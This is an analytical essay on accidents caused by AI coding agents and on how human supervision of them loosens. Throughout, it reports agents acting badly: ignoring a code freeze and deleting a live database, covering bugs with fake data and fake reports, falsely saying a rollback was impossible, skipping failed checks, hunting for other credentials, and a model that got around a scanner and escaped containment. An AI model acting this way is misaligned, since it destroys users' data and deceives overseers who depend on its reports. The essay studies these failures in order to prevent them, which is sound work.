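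He expected to restore the backup from 2 a.m., but the deletion had removed every snapshot he could see. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10 percent to his bill, and the staff found a snapshot he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and the table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and an automated job restores the latest one every night and runs a query to check that it works.

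### Lemkin's database

Lemkin's early posts were enthusiastic. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he built a prototype in a few hours and by 17 July was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, except perhaps for some in childhood. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article reporting that his app and its database were both inside Replit and that he had been working with the agent for nine days.

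Lemkin had warnings shortly before the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his complaint that the agent had spent a day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a test result. He carried on with the project under what his posts call a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent could still alter the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran unauthorized commands during the freeze and wiped the records.

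Some retellings make the story simpler than the record supports. According to the headline of @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese overview of agent accidents, Lemkin forbade the change eleven times before the database disappeared. The Register reports him saying that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but he says this in a video that also covers a database of 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been talking about the invented records.

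Reports also quote the agent's explanations as if they were reliable accounts of why it acted. Fortune says it "admitted" to panicking when its queries returned nothing, and Tom's Hardware quotes it as having "panicked instead of thinking". @IT instead reports that the agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer, which may not describe what led to the action. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried one.

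Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV also reports that he promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on an app could not reach the app's live data. Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

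Lemkin went back to Replit on 19 July. The next day he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and reported that the agent had broken another freeze seconds later. He later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data.

### Two versions of the AWS outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let the tool, Kiro, make changes in mid-December and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The affected service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's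 approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't explain the decision to delete it. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. If so, someone had either configured Kiro to act without asking or approved the deletion, and Amazon does not say which.

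Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

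Amazon had further trouble in March 2026, when its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that internal documents listed the company's own AI initiatives as a cause until someone removed the reference. The article's headline attributes the trouble to inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old wiki. Bad advice is a different failure from an agent deleting something itself, but Amazon responded to both with more human review.

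### The stock-options files and other deletions

The developer in the September case had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. These are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live files.

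A second article, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, explains how the deletion happened. The project's script could not refresh the test copy in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script, which protected links at the top level but not those in subfolders. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 were copies it was supposed to remove. Version control usually makes an agent's edits reversible, but the script also deleted the stored contents and history in the project's Git directory, and the developer had no remote copy.

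Other deletions are less well documented. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that in April an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* links the accident to the name PocketOS and adds that the backups were also deleted, despite safety instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent responded to an obstacle by deleting a storage volume at Railway, a cloud host.

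In July, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. @IT describes a December 2025 case in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project. The agent ran a delete command that covered the user's whole home directory, including the store of saved passwords, and the user could not recover it.

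### Anthropic's internal log

Companies rarely publish accidents that do little damage, so the examples Anthropic has released from its internal log are unusual. They include the deleted remote branches, the uploaded access token and the attempted production migrations described earlier.

Anthropic also adapted several entries to illustrate what auto mode should block:

- A user asked for a cleanup of old branches. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the local ones.
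- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.
- After a login error, an agent searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens.
- An agent prepared to share a script through GitHub's Gist service to get help with debugging, although the contents might have been confidential.
- A check failed before a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

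Anthropic's threat analysis distinguishes overeager behavior, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorized, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect. The public accidents can be sorted the same way. Lemkin's agent acted against instructions, and according to РИАМО, the agent in the April deletion did too. Grigorev's agent and the one in the stock-options case were doing roughly what the user had asked, but a state file or a link made the effect much larger than expected.

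A person who reviews commands carefully can often recognize an overeager action, because nobody asked for it. An honest mistake can be harder to catch, because the command may look right when the danger depends on a fact that the approval prompt does not show. Grigorev could not have learned from the words `terraform destroy` which state file was in place.

The log is evidence that agents sometimes go too far even inside the company that makes them, but it is not evidence of drift, because Anthropic does not say what permissions the employees had given the agents, how long they had used them, or whether they had tolerated similar actions before.

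### Tolerated departures and single mistakes

Grigorev's accident is the clearest case of someone having already tolerated departures from good practice. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". He combined two projects against advice, skipped the plan, and kept delegating deletions after the unexpected list had shown that the setup was unreliable. That list was a near miss, but he treated it as a mess to clean up.

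Most of this happened within about an hour, though, so it shows shortcuts building on one another rather than a standard loosening over months. He writes that he had treated Terraform commands as work to delegate, which suggests an older habit, but he does not say when it started or how many uneventful runs had encouraged it.

Lemkin tolerated warning signs, since he carried on after the agent had invented data. But he had also imposed a freeze, so his supervision wasn't getting looser. The accident mainly shows that the setup was bad from the first day, because nothing separated the agent's work from the live data. When Masad said such a deletion should never be possible, he acknowledged a standard that his product did not meet. There is no public evidence that Replit reviewed earlier deletions and accepted them, as NASA did with O-ring damage.

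Whether the AWS outage involved drift depends on which version is correct. If the employees are right, AWS let engineers who used AI tools work without a check it normally required, which would be the closest parallel to Vaughan's account. If Amazon is right, one role had the wrong permissions. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon's version that mandatory peer review came only afterward, but a company might add such a rule in either case. The other outage would count as a warning only if it came first, and neither version gives the order.

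In the stock-options case, the developer had tolerated a lack of backups. In an archived copy of the post, the developer admits to not using GitHub properly, a shortcut that had presumably caused no harm until then. A single mistake in a script caused the deletion. The ten successful jobs were weak grounds for confidence, because even if all eleven jobs had been alike, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

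In each of the other deletions, in April, in July and in the user's home directory, an agent able to delete data took one wrong action. The published accounts don't mention earlier departures from safe practice.

A clear example of misplaced trust after a successful trial comes from outside coding. 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* recounts how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it behaved correctly. In late February 2026 she gave it access to her real Gmail account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

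No published account of these accidents describes a developer who went from reading approval prompts to skimming them and then turning them off. This is only weak evidence against drift, because the accounts start shortly before the damage. To detect drift, investigators would need the developer's settings files and session logs from the preceding months, and no published investigation of these cases has used them.

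### Why nobody knows the accident rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, has the largest published count of cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, at 188. According to РИАМО, the count is based on 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. Cyera's researchers recorded real damage in 137 of those 344, including 65 in which an agent deleted data.

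These numbers cannot be turned into an accident rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong and an unknown share of accidents never becomes public. If N is the number of sessions, p the chance of an accident in each, and s the share of accidents reported publicly, then the expected number of reports is N × p × s, and only that product is known.

If companies ran 100 million agent sessions in the period, a figure invented for illustration, and one deletion in ten became public, Cyera's 65 reports would imply a deletion in about one session in 154,000. If only one deletion in a thousand became public, the rate would be about one in 1,540. Uncertainty about the number of sessions would widen this hundredfold range.

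The public cases are not a random sample either. The headlines about Lemkin, the April database, the July database and the stock-options files all mention an apology from the agent, which suggests that an accident with a quotable apology is more likely to get coverage. Tom's Hardware reported the loss of a law professor's lecture notes even though he recovered them from Dropbox, but a company that restores its data overnight has little reason to disclose an embarrassing accident.

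It can also be unclear whether an agent caused an accident. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent deleted the finished edit of a reality show. The broadcaster blames human factors and a failed backup system but does not rule out that AI was involved.

Missing data on uneventful sessions also weakens conclusions about causes. Cyera found that agents in the damaging cases almost always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before dangerous commands. Estimating how much these conditions raise the risk also requires the share of uneventful sessions that ran the same way. If, hypothetically, 90 percent of accidents and 25 percent of uneventful sessions ran without confirmation, the odds of an accident would be 27 times higher without confirmation than with it.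 If 80 percent of uneventful sessions ran without confirmation, the odds would be only 2.25 times higher.

Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes that people would have refused to confirm the harmful actions, yet 86 percent of Anthropic's paid testers approved a planted dangerous command, and Grigorev accepted the command that destroyed his platform. Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies decide they need more control over agents.

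People also reconstruct causes after they know the outcome. Grigorev calls the list of unexpected resources his "first warning sign", but on another evening he might have cleaned up the duplicates without incident and forgotten the list. Nobody publishes a postmortem when nothing goes wrong, so readers can't tell how often the same sequence ends harmlessly. Those involved may also benefit from a particular explanation, as Amazon does from blaming access controls.

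The available percentages are not accident rates. Anthropic's comparison of harm under manual approval and auto mode, for example, covers only flagged sessions. @IT repeats Anthropic's percentages without that qualification, which makes them look like accident rates.

Error rates are high in laboratory tests because researchers design the tasks to tempt the agent into error. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on two such studies. *Overeager Coding Agents* covers about 7,500 runs with four products. Claude Code went beyond the request in 0 percent of runs when the instructions included a sentence requiring the user's consent, and in 17.1 percent when the researchers removed it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested three agents on 2,208 deliberately underspecified infrastructure tasks, and between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs crossed at least one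 boundary. Warnings about the consequences made little difference when the target was unclear.

The tests are useful for comparing products and instructions under the same conditions. Their percentages would apply to a developer's own work only if the tasks were equally ambiguous and the agent had access to the same things.

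## How to tell drift from earned trust, and how to correct drift

The published accident reports describe supervision only shortly before the damage, so a team that wants to know whether its own supervision is loosening has to check while nothing is going wrong. It also needs a way to tell drift from earned trust. Trust is earned when the freedom given to an agent is in proportion to the evidence, and that evidence covers the actions and conditions in which the agent will have that freedom.

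### Five questions

A team can ask five questions about any freedom it has given an agent:

1. Did someone decide to grant it and record the reason?
2. Does the evidence cover these actions, this model and this environment?
3. Would someone have noticed harm?
4. Does anyone count the anomalies?
5. Can someone outside the delivery schedule say no?

The questions follow from the theories and accidents described earlier, and nobody has tested them as a set. A good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. NASA would have passed a check of its O-ring paperwork alone, because it recorded its reasons for accepting the damage, inspected the recovered boosters and tracked what it found. But its evidence did not cover a launch at 31°F, and no safety representative took part in the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch.

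A useful record includes the reason for each permission. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets an agent install routine library updates unsupervised because the team considers its tests and vulnerability scanner sufficient. For changes to the login code, the team requires a human-approved plan, then step-by-step review. If the team later stops using the scanner, anyone who reads the record can see that the reason for allowing unsupervised updates no longer holds.

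Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that an agent can safely replace passwords, and after a change of model or prompts, even its ability to restart services safely has to be established again. She also warns against defining success too loosely. A restart command can finish without an error even though the service never recovers, so a team that checks only the command will count a failure as a success.

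Counting anomalies requires a record of the proposals that people rejected, corrected or left unanswered, as well as the actions that ran. If a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range, the approval rate is 100 percent even though the agent would have made a mistake every time on its own.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies building AI models have safety staff who can halt a release and who do not report to the managers responsible for release dates. They also want safety objections answered in writing. An individual developer has no such staff, and the nearest equivalent is a limit that the developer cannot lift in a moment of impatience, such as a production password that only a colleague holds.

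### Three cases

The same setting can be reasonable in one place and reckless in another, so the questions have to be applied to a whole arrangement:

| | Bypass mode in a container without credentials | Allow rules piling up on machines that can reach production | A maker changing a default after publishing an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided and recorded? | Yes, in the container's configuration | Each rule separately, but never the total | Yes, publicly |
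| Does the evidence fit? | Yes, if the container is sound | No, the scripts and the access have changed since | Partly, with little on subtle oversteps |
| Would someone notice harm? | Most harm stays inside, but not flaws in the finished code | Deletions yes, copied passwords probably not | Partly, through sessions flagged for review |
| Are anomalies counted? | Only if someone logs blocked connections | Rarely | Yes |
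| Can an outsider say no? | Yes, whoever controls the credentials | Only if administrators manage the settings | Users and administrators can opt out, but outside testers had no veto |

In the container, the developer is trusting the boundary much more than the agent, so a long record of good behavior is almost unnecessary. A new model can still change the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. If the container has a network connection, the agent could also send out the source code it is working on. Bypass mode is well justified here as long as the container stays as it is. Drift would begin when someone adds an access token to get past an error message and leaves it there.

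A team that keeps accumulating allow rules has drifted, even if it has never had an accident. Suppose eight developers each save one rule every two weeks. After a year their agents have 208 standing permissions, and nobody has approved the full set. Each rule may have been sensible when a developer saved it, before the scripts and the machine's access changed. Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

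Anthropic's switch to auto mode is an example from a maker of coding agents. It resembles earned trust more than drift because Anthropic made the decision openly and published its failures. But on the published evidence, the case for the switch is weaker for Anthropic's other apps than for Claude Code. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers on three plans, while noting that the data in its post covered only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, and it may have other test results.

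### Limiting the damage

The remedies differ greatly in how much anyone has tested them on coding agents:

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence from coding agents | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Configuration for each new capability | Fewer prompts, and at least one escape | Computer security |
| Narrow credentials | Tasks that fail for lack of access | Company accounts without a comparison | Computer security |
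| Tested backups | Storage and practice restores | Accident reports | Computer operations |
| Approval for irreversible actions, with freedom widened by action type | Reviewers' time and slow promotion | Proposals, but no trial of the whole scheme | Automation research |
| Expiry dates on exceptions | Regular renewals | None | Temporary access rights |
| Shared log of near misses | Time, and fear of blame | Some logs, but no measured effect on accidents | Aviation |
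| Planted test actions | Extra interruptions | One large experiment, which measured attention but did not try to improve it | Airport screening |
| Written team norms | Meetings and upkeep | Practitioners' accounts | Many workplaces |

Sandboxes, narrow credentials and backups work even when nobody is paying attention, so they are the natural place to start. Sandboxes are the best studied of the three, but the main published figure, an 84 percent cut in Claude Code's permission prompts, measures convenience. No published study compares accident rates inside and outside a sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

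Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do by mistake or under an attacker's influence. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught this, but an account without the power to grant that role would have prevented the grant even if no reviewer had noticed. In a service Jarmak runs, the agent acts under the user's identity, so it never has more authority than the user. This approach fails when the user's own permissions are too broad, which is Amazon's explanation for the outage involving its agent Kiro. It can also block legitimate work when the user lacks a permission that a shared account used to supply.

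A backup reduces the harm from an accident, which changes how much supervision is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 400-hour repair added an expected loss of 19 minutes to every session. If a tested backup cuts the repair to four hours, the expected loss is about 12 seconds. But the backup must be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the main database and its recovery copy could be reached in the same way, so one failure could affect both. Someone also has to practice restoring the backup, as Grigorev now does.

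Developers seem to want these limits. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom and categorized 175 answers. Two thirds mentioned reliability, and 59 percent asked for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo. The answers don't show whether developers would then delegate safely.

### Widening freedom by type of action

Some tasks require an agent to change things that have no backup. Jarmak recommends treating each type of action separately, recording every proposal and its outcome, and giving the agent more freedom one step at a time. A person must always approve irreversible actions with wide effects, however well the agent has done.

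She quotes a practitioner's suggestion that an agent might earn more freedom once people approve about 95 percent of its proposals without changes, but notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. The number of proposals matters as much as the percentage. By the Wilson formula used earlier, a 90 percent rate of unmodified approval has a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 98 percent if it comes from 10 proposals and 83 to 94 percent if it comes from 100.

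A team's record may never be long enough to show that an agent's risk of causing a rare disaster is acceptably low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 production migrations end in disaster takes about 3,000 migrations without one. A team that runs two a week would need almost 29 years. The team's own record therefore can't justify letting an agent run these migrations unsupervised, which is the best argument for the permanent floor.

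Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a formula. Their rule looks at successive windows of an agent's outputs for one skill and calculates ρ(W), the share of outputs in window W that a person had to correct. The agent may move up a level when:

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, and a person has authorized the change

Here τ is the highest correction rate the team will accept. If the team has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the outputs must also pass that. Suppose each window holds 50 outputs, τ is 5 percent, and people correct 10, 7, 5, 3 and then 2 outputs in successive windows. In the fourth window the correction rate is 6 percent, which is too high. In the fifth it is 4 percent, down from 14 percent three windows earlier, so a person may authorize the promotion. If quality falls later, the system automatically withdraws the added freedom.

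Read literally, the promotion rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in any window, because that agent could never show improvement. The more serious problem is that corrections would fall in the same way whether the agent was improving or the reviewer was gradually paying less attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting occasional checks to see whether reviewers are still looking. They work for a company, Pheo, and their small pilot tested quality scoring and the response to unfamiliar requests, but it did not test the promotion rule or involve coding agents.

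*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent keeps a level for a class of task only while its results on a fixed set of tests meet a threshold, and it loses the level if, for example, a new model scores below that threshold. This handles outdated evidence better than a rising count of successful sessions does. By contrast, Hedwig, the prototype by Shukla and colleagues, adjusts its own autonomy without anyone recording a decision.

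Even with separate records, a team can be too quick to relax. In the example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, the team reconsiders its oversight after library updates have run for a quarter without incident, while two changes to the login code have raised serious questions. If the quarter included 60 updates, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 20 on the accident rate. That may be good enough for updates the team can reverse, but a clean record doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts a library next month.

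Keeping human approval for irreversible actions need not take much time. Anthropic's usage study classified 0.8 percent of agents' actions as irreversible, so a session of 125 actions would need about one such prompt on average. But the prompt only helps if people read it, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted commands even early in a session. The prompt should therefore show what the action will change. For `terraform destroy`, a list of the resources about to be deleted would be most useful. Wu and colleagues suggest such previews, but list their effect on decisions as a hypothesis for future work.

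The software must also obey the person's answer. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that her agents were not allowed to make, then audited it and found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a component of the check was missing. She recommends breaking each part of such a check in a safe environment and confirming that a rejected action cannot run. She acknowledges that her whole chapter on autonomy rests on seven pieces of evidence, only two of them strong.

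### Expiry dates and written norms

A temporary exception with an expiry date can't become permanent just because everyone forgot it. For the team with 208 allow rules, reviewing every rule at two minutes each would take about seven hours. Nobody has published a test of expiry dates on coding agents' permissions.

The Challenger case suggests how expiry dates on agents' permissions could fail. Marshall's waivers of the launch constraint in effect expired after a single launch, and Mulloy simply renewed them for the next flight. If renewal is a formality, an expiry date adds paperwork without making anyone reconsider the exception. A stricter rule would let a permission expire unless someone who does not benefit from it gives a new reason to renew it. The permission would also end whenever the model, the tool or the agent's credentials change.

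Written norms help a team recognize exceptions. Wu and colleagues found that agents' freedom depended mostly on the individual developer, so they advise teams to agree on which actions agents may take freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

The blog charity.wtf describes how the software company Honeycomb began writing its norms for using AI. The author held voluntary discussions in groups of up to ten and asked open questions, such as what had annoyed people about AI lately. Much of the anger had subsided by the time the company released the documents internally. The post does not report whether anyone worked more safely afterward, but the method could help a team discuss precautions and shortcuts that people had kept private.

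A written norm does little if nothing makes the agent follow it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in instruction files for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the tool's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 percent of them, and comparison with human judgments showed that this estimate was too high. Permission rules cannot enforce "never commit secrets," for example, because they do not inspect file contents. When a setting can express the norm, it is better than a written instruction. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro block recursive deletion outright. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

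### Sharing near misses

Developers can spot a danger before it causes an accident by keeping a log of near misses, especially if the whole team shares it. For coding agents, useful entries would include blocked commands, restored files, and actions that a developer stopped in time. The log also needs a count of sessions, because ten near misses in 100 sessions is a much higher rate than ten in 10,000.

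People have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories adopt an anonymous reporting system that does not assign fault, modeled on aviation's, but they do not test it. A small team may find anonymity impossible because everyone knows who was working on the payment code. A manager who promises not to assign blame will have to keep that promise after the first expensive mistake.

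The nearest public equivalent is *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). It classifies each case by the authority the agent actually exercised, regardless of the maximum the product advertises, which makes cases easier to compare across products. For example, it codes the deletion at Replit as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had given it. Like other public counts, the registry will miss most of the small incidents that a team could learn from.

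### Planting test actions

At airports, software inserts artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A team could measure its reviewers' attention directly by doing the same with approval prompts, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

The testers' results also help explain ordinary approval rates. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission requests. If they, like the testers, caught only 13.6 percent of the requests that deserved refusal, and rejected nothing else, about 22 percent of all requests would deserve refusal, which seems far too many. Either users are more careful than the testers, or most of the actions they reject are harmless ones they did not want.

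Nobody has shown that regular planted tests make developers more attentive. The tests take time, and a reviewer who notices one may start treating every strange request as a drill. Small teams will get only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 3 of 20 planted requests, the 95 percent interval for their true detection rate runs from about 5 to 36 percent, which is enough to show that the review is not working but not to rank the reviewers. The planted requests should resemble real oversteps, such as deleting a colleague's branch during a cleanup, since obviously destructive commands test only whether reviewers catch the easiest cases.

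### OpenAI's pause

In 2026 OpenAI stopped internal use of a model because of anomalies that it had not anticipated in its evaluations. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use, it was instructed to post benchmark results only to Slack, but it posted them to a public GitHub repository, which the benchmark's instructions called for. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. In a separate incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately got around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

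OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

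Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

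OpenAI treated the behavior as a reason to stop, changed the system, tested the change on the cases that had gone wrong, and returned with narrower access. Organizations should treat anomalies this way, rather than repeatedly waiving them as Marshall did. But OpenAI may have underrated one of the misses it called low severity. The model had stuck processes and issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did not execute. If OpenAI judged severity by the result, it treated a near miss as a small problem only because the command happened to fail.

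OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, so the pause does not show that an outsider could have overruled it. The pause did not settle the wider problem either. Barkett and colleagues cite the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation. In August OpenAI put a major training run on hold over cyber risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, reduced standing privileges and tightened network restrictions. This resembles permission by action type, since each kind of work had to meet the new standard before restarting.

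### Workarounds and risk compensation

Most of these remedies add friction, which can push people toward riskier practices. Anthropic writes that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely. Rasmussen's theory predicts this because it holds that people move toward less effort until something stops them. The evidence for this effect comes from company accounts and settings data, which don't show how many people would have kept permission prompts on if there had been fewer of them.

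The objection is a good reason to add friction in only a few places. A team can let edits and tests run freely in a sandbox and reserve reviewers for actions that can't be undone. It can also make the safe route the quicker one, for example by providing a ready-made container so that developers don't have to configure one under deadline. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening protection. If people still find ways around a check, those workarounds are anomalies worth counting, and sometimes the cause will be a badly designed check.

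Protection may also lead people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory car safety equipment by driving so much more dangerously that it saved no lives overall. Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. A developer with good backups might stop reading the agent's commands, or let it work on a database that used to be off limits.

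The survey by Wu and colleagues offers only weak evidence on whether safeguards make people bolder with coding agents. If they did, developers with more safeguards should also give their agents more freedom. The survey found no such relation, though it could have missed a modest one.

Compensation cancels a protection only if exposure grows as fast as harm per session falls. If a sandbox removes 90 percent of the expected harm from each session, a developer would have to run ten times as many similar sessions to lose the benefit. A change in the kind of work is a greater danger, because one session with a production password can put more at risk than a thousand without it. A container without credentials protects fairly well against this change, because the developer has to add the password before taking the larger risk, and a colleague can control who has it. A reviewing model such as auto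 mode's protects less well, because a developer who trusts the model can point the agent at production without changing any setting.
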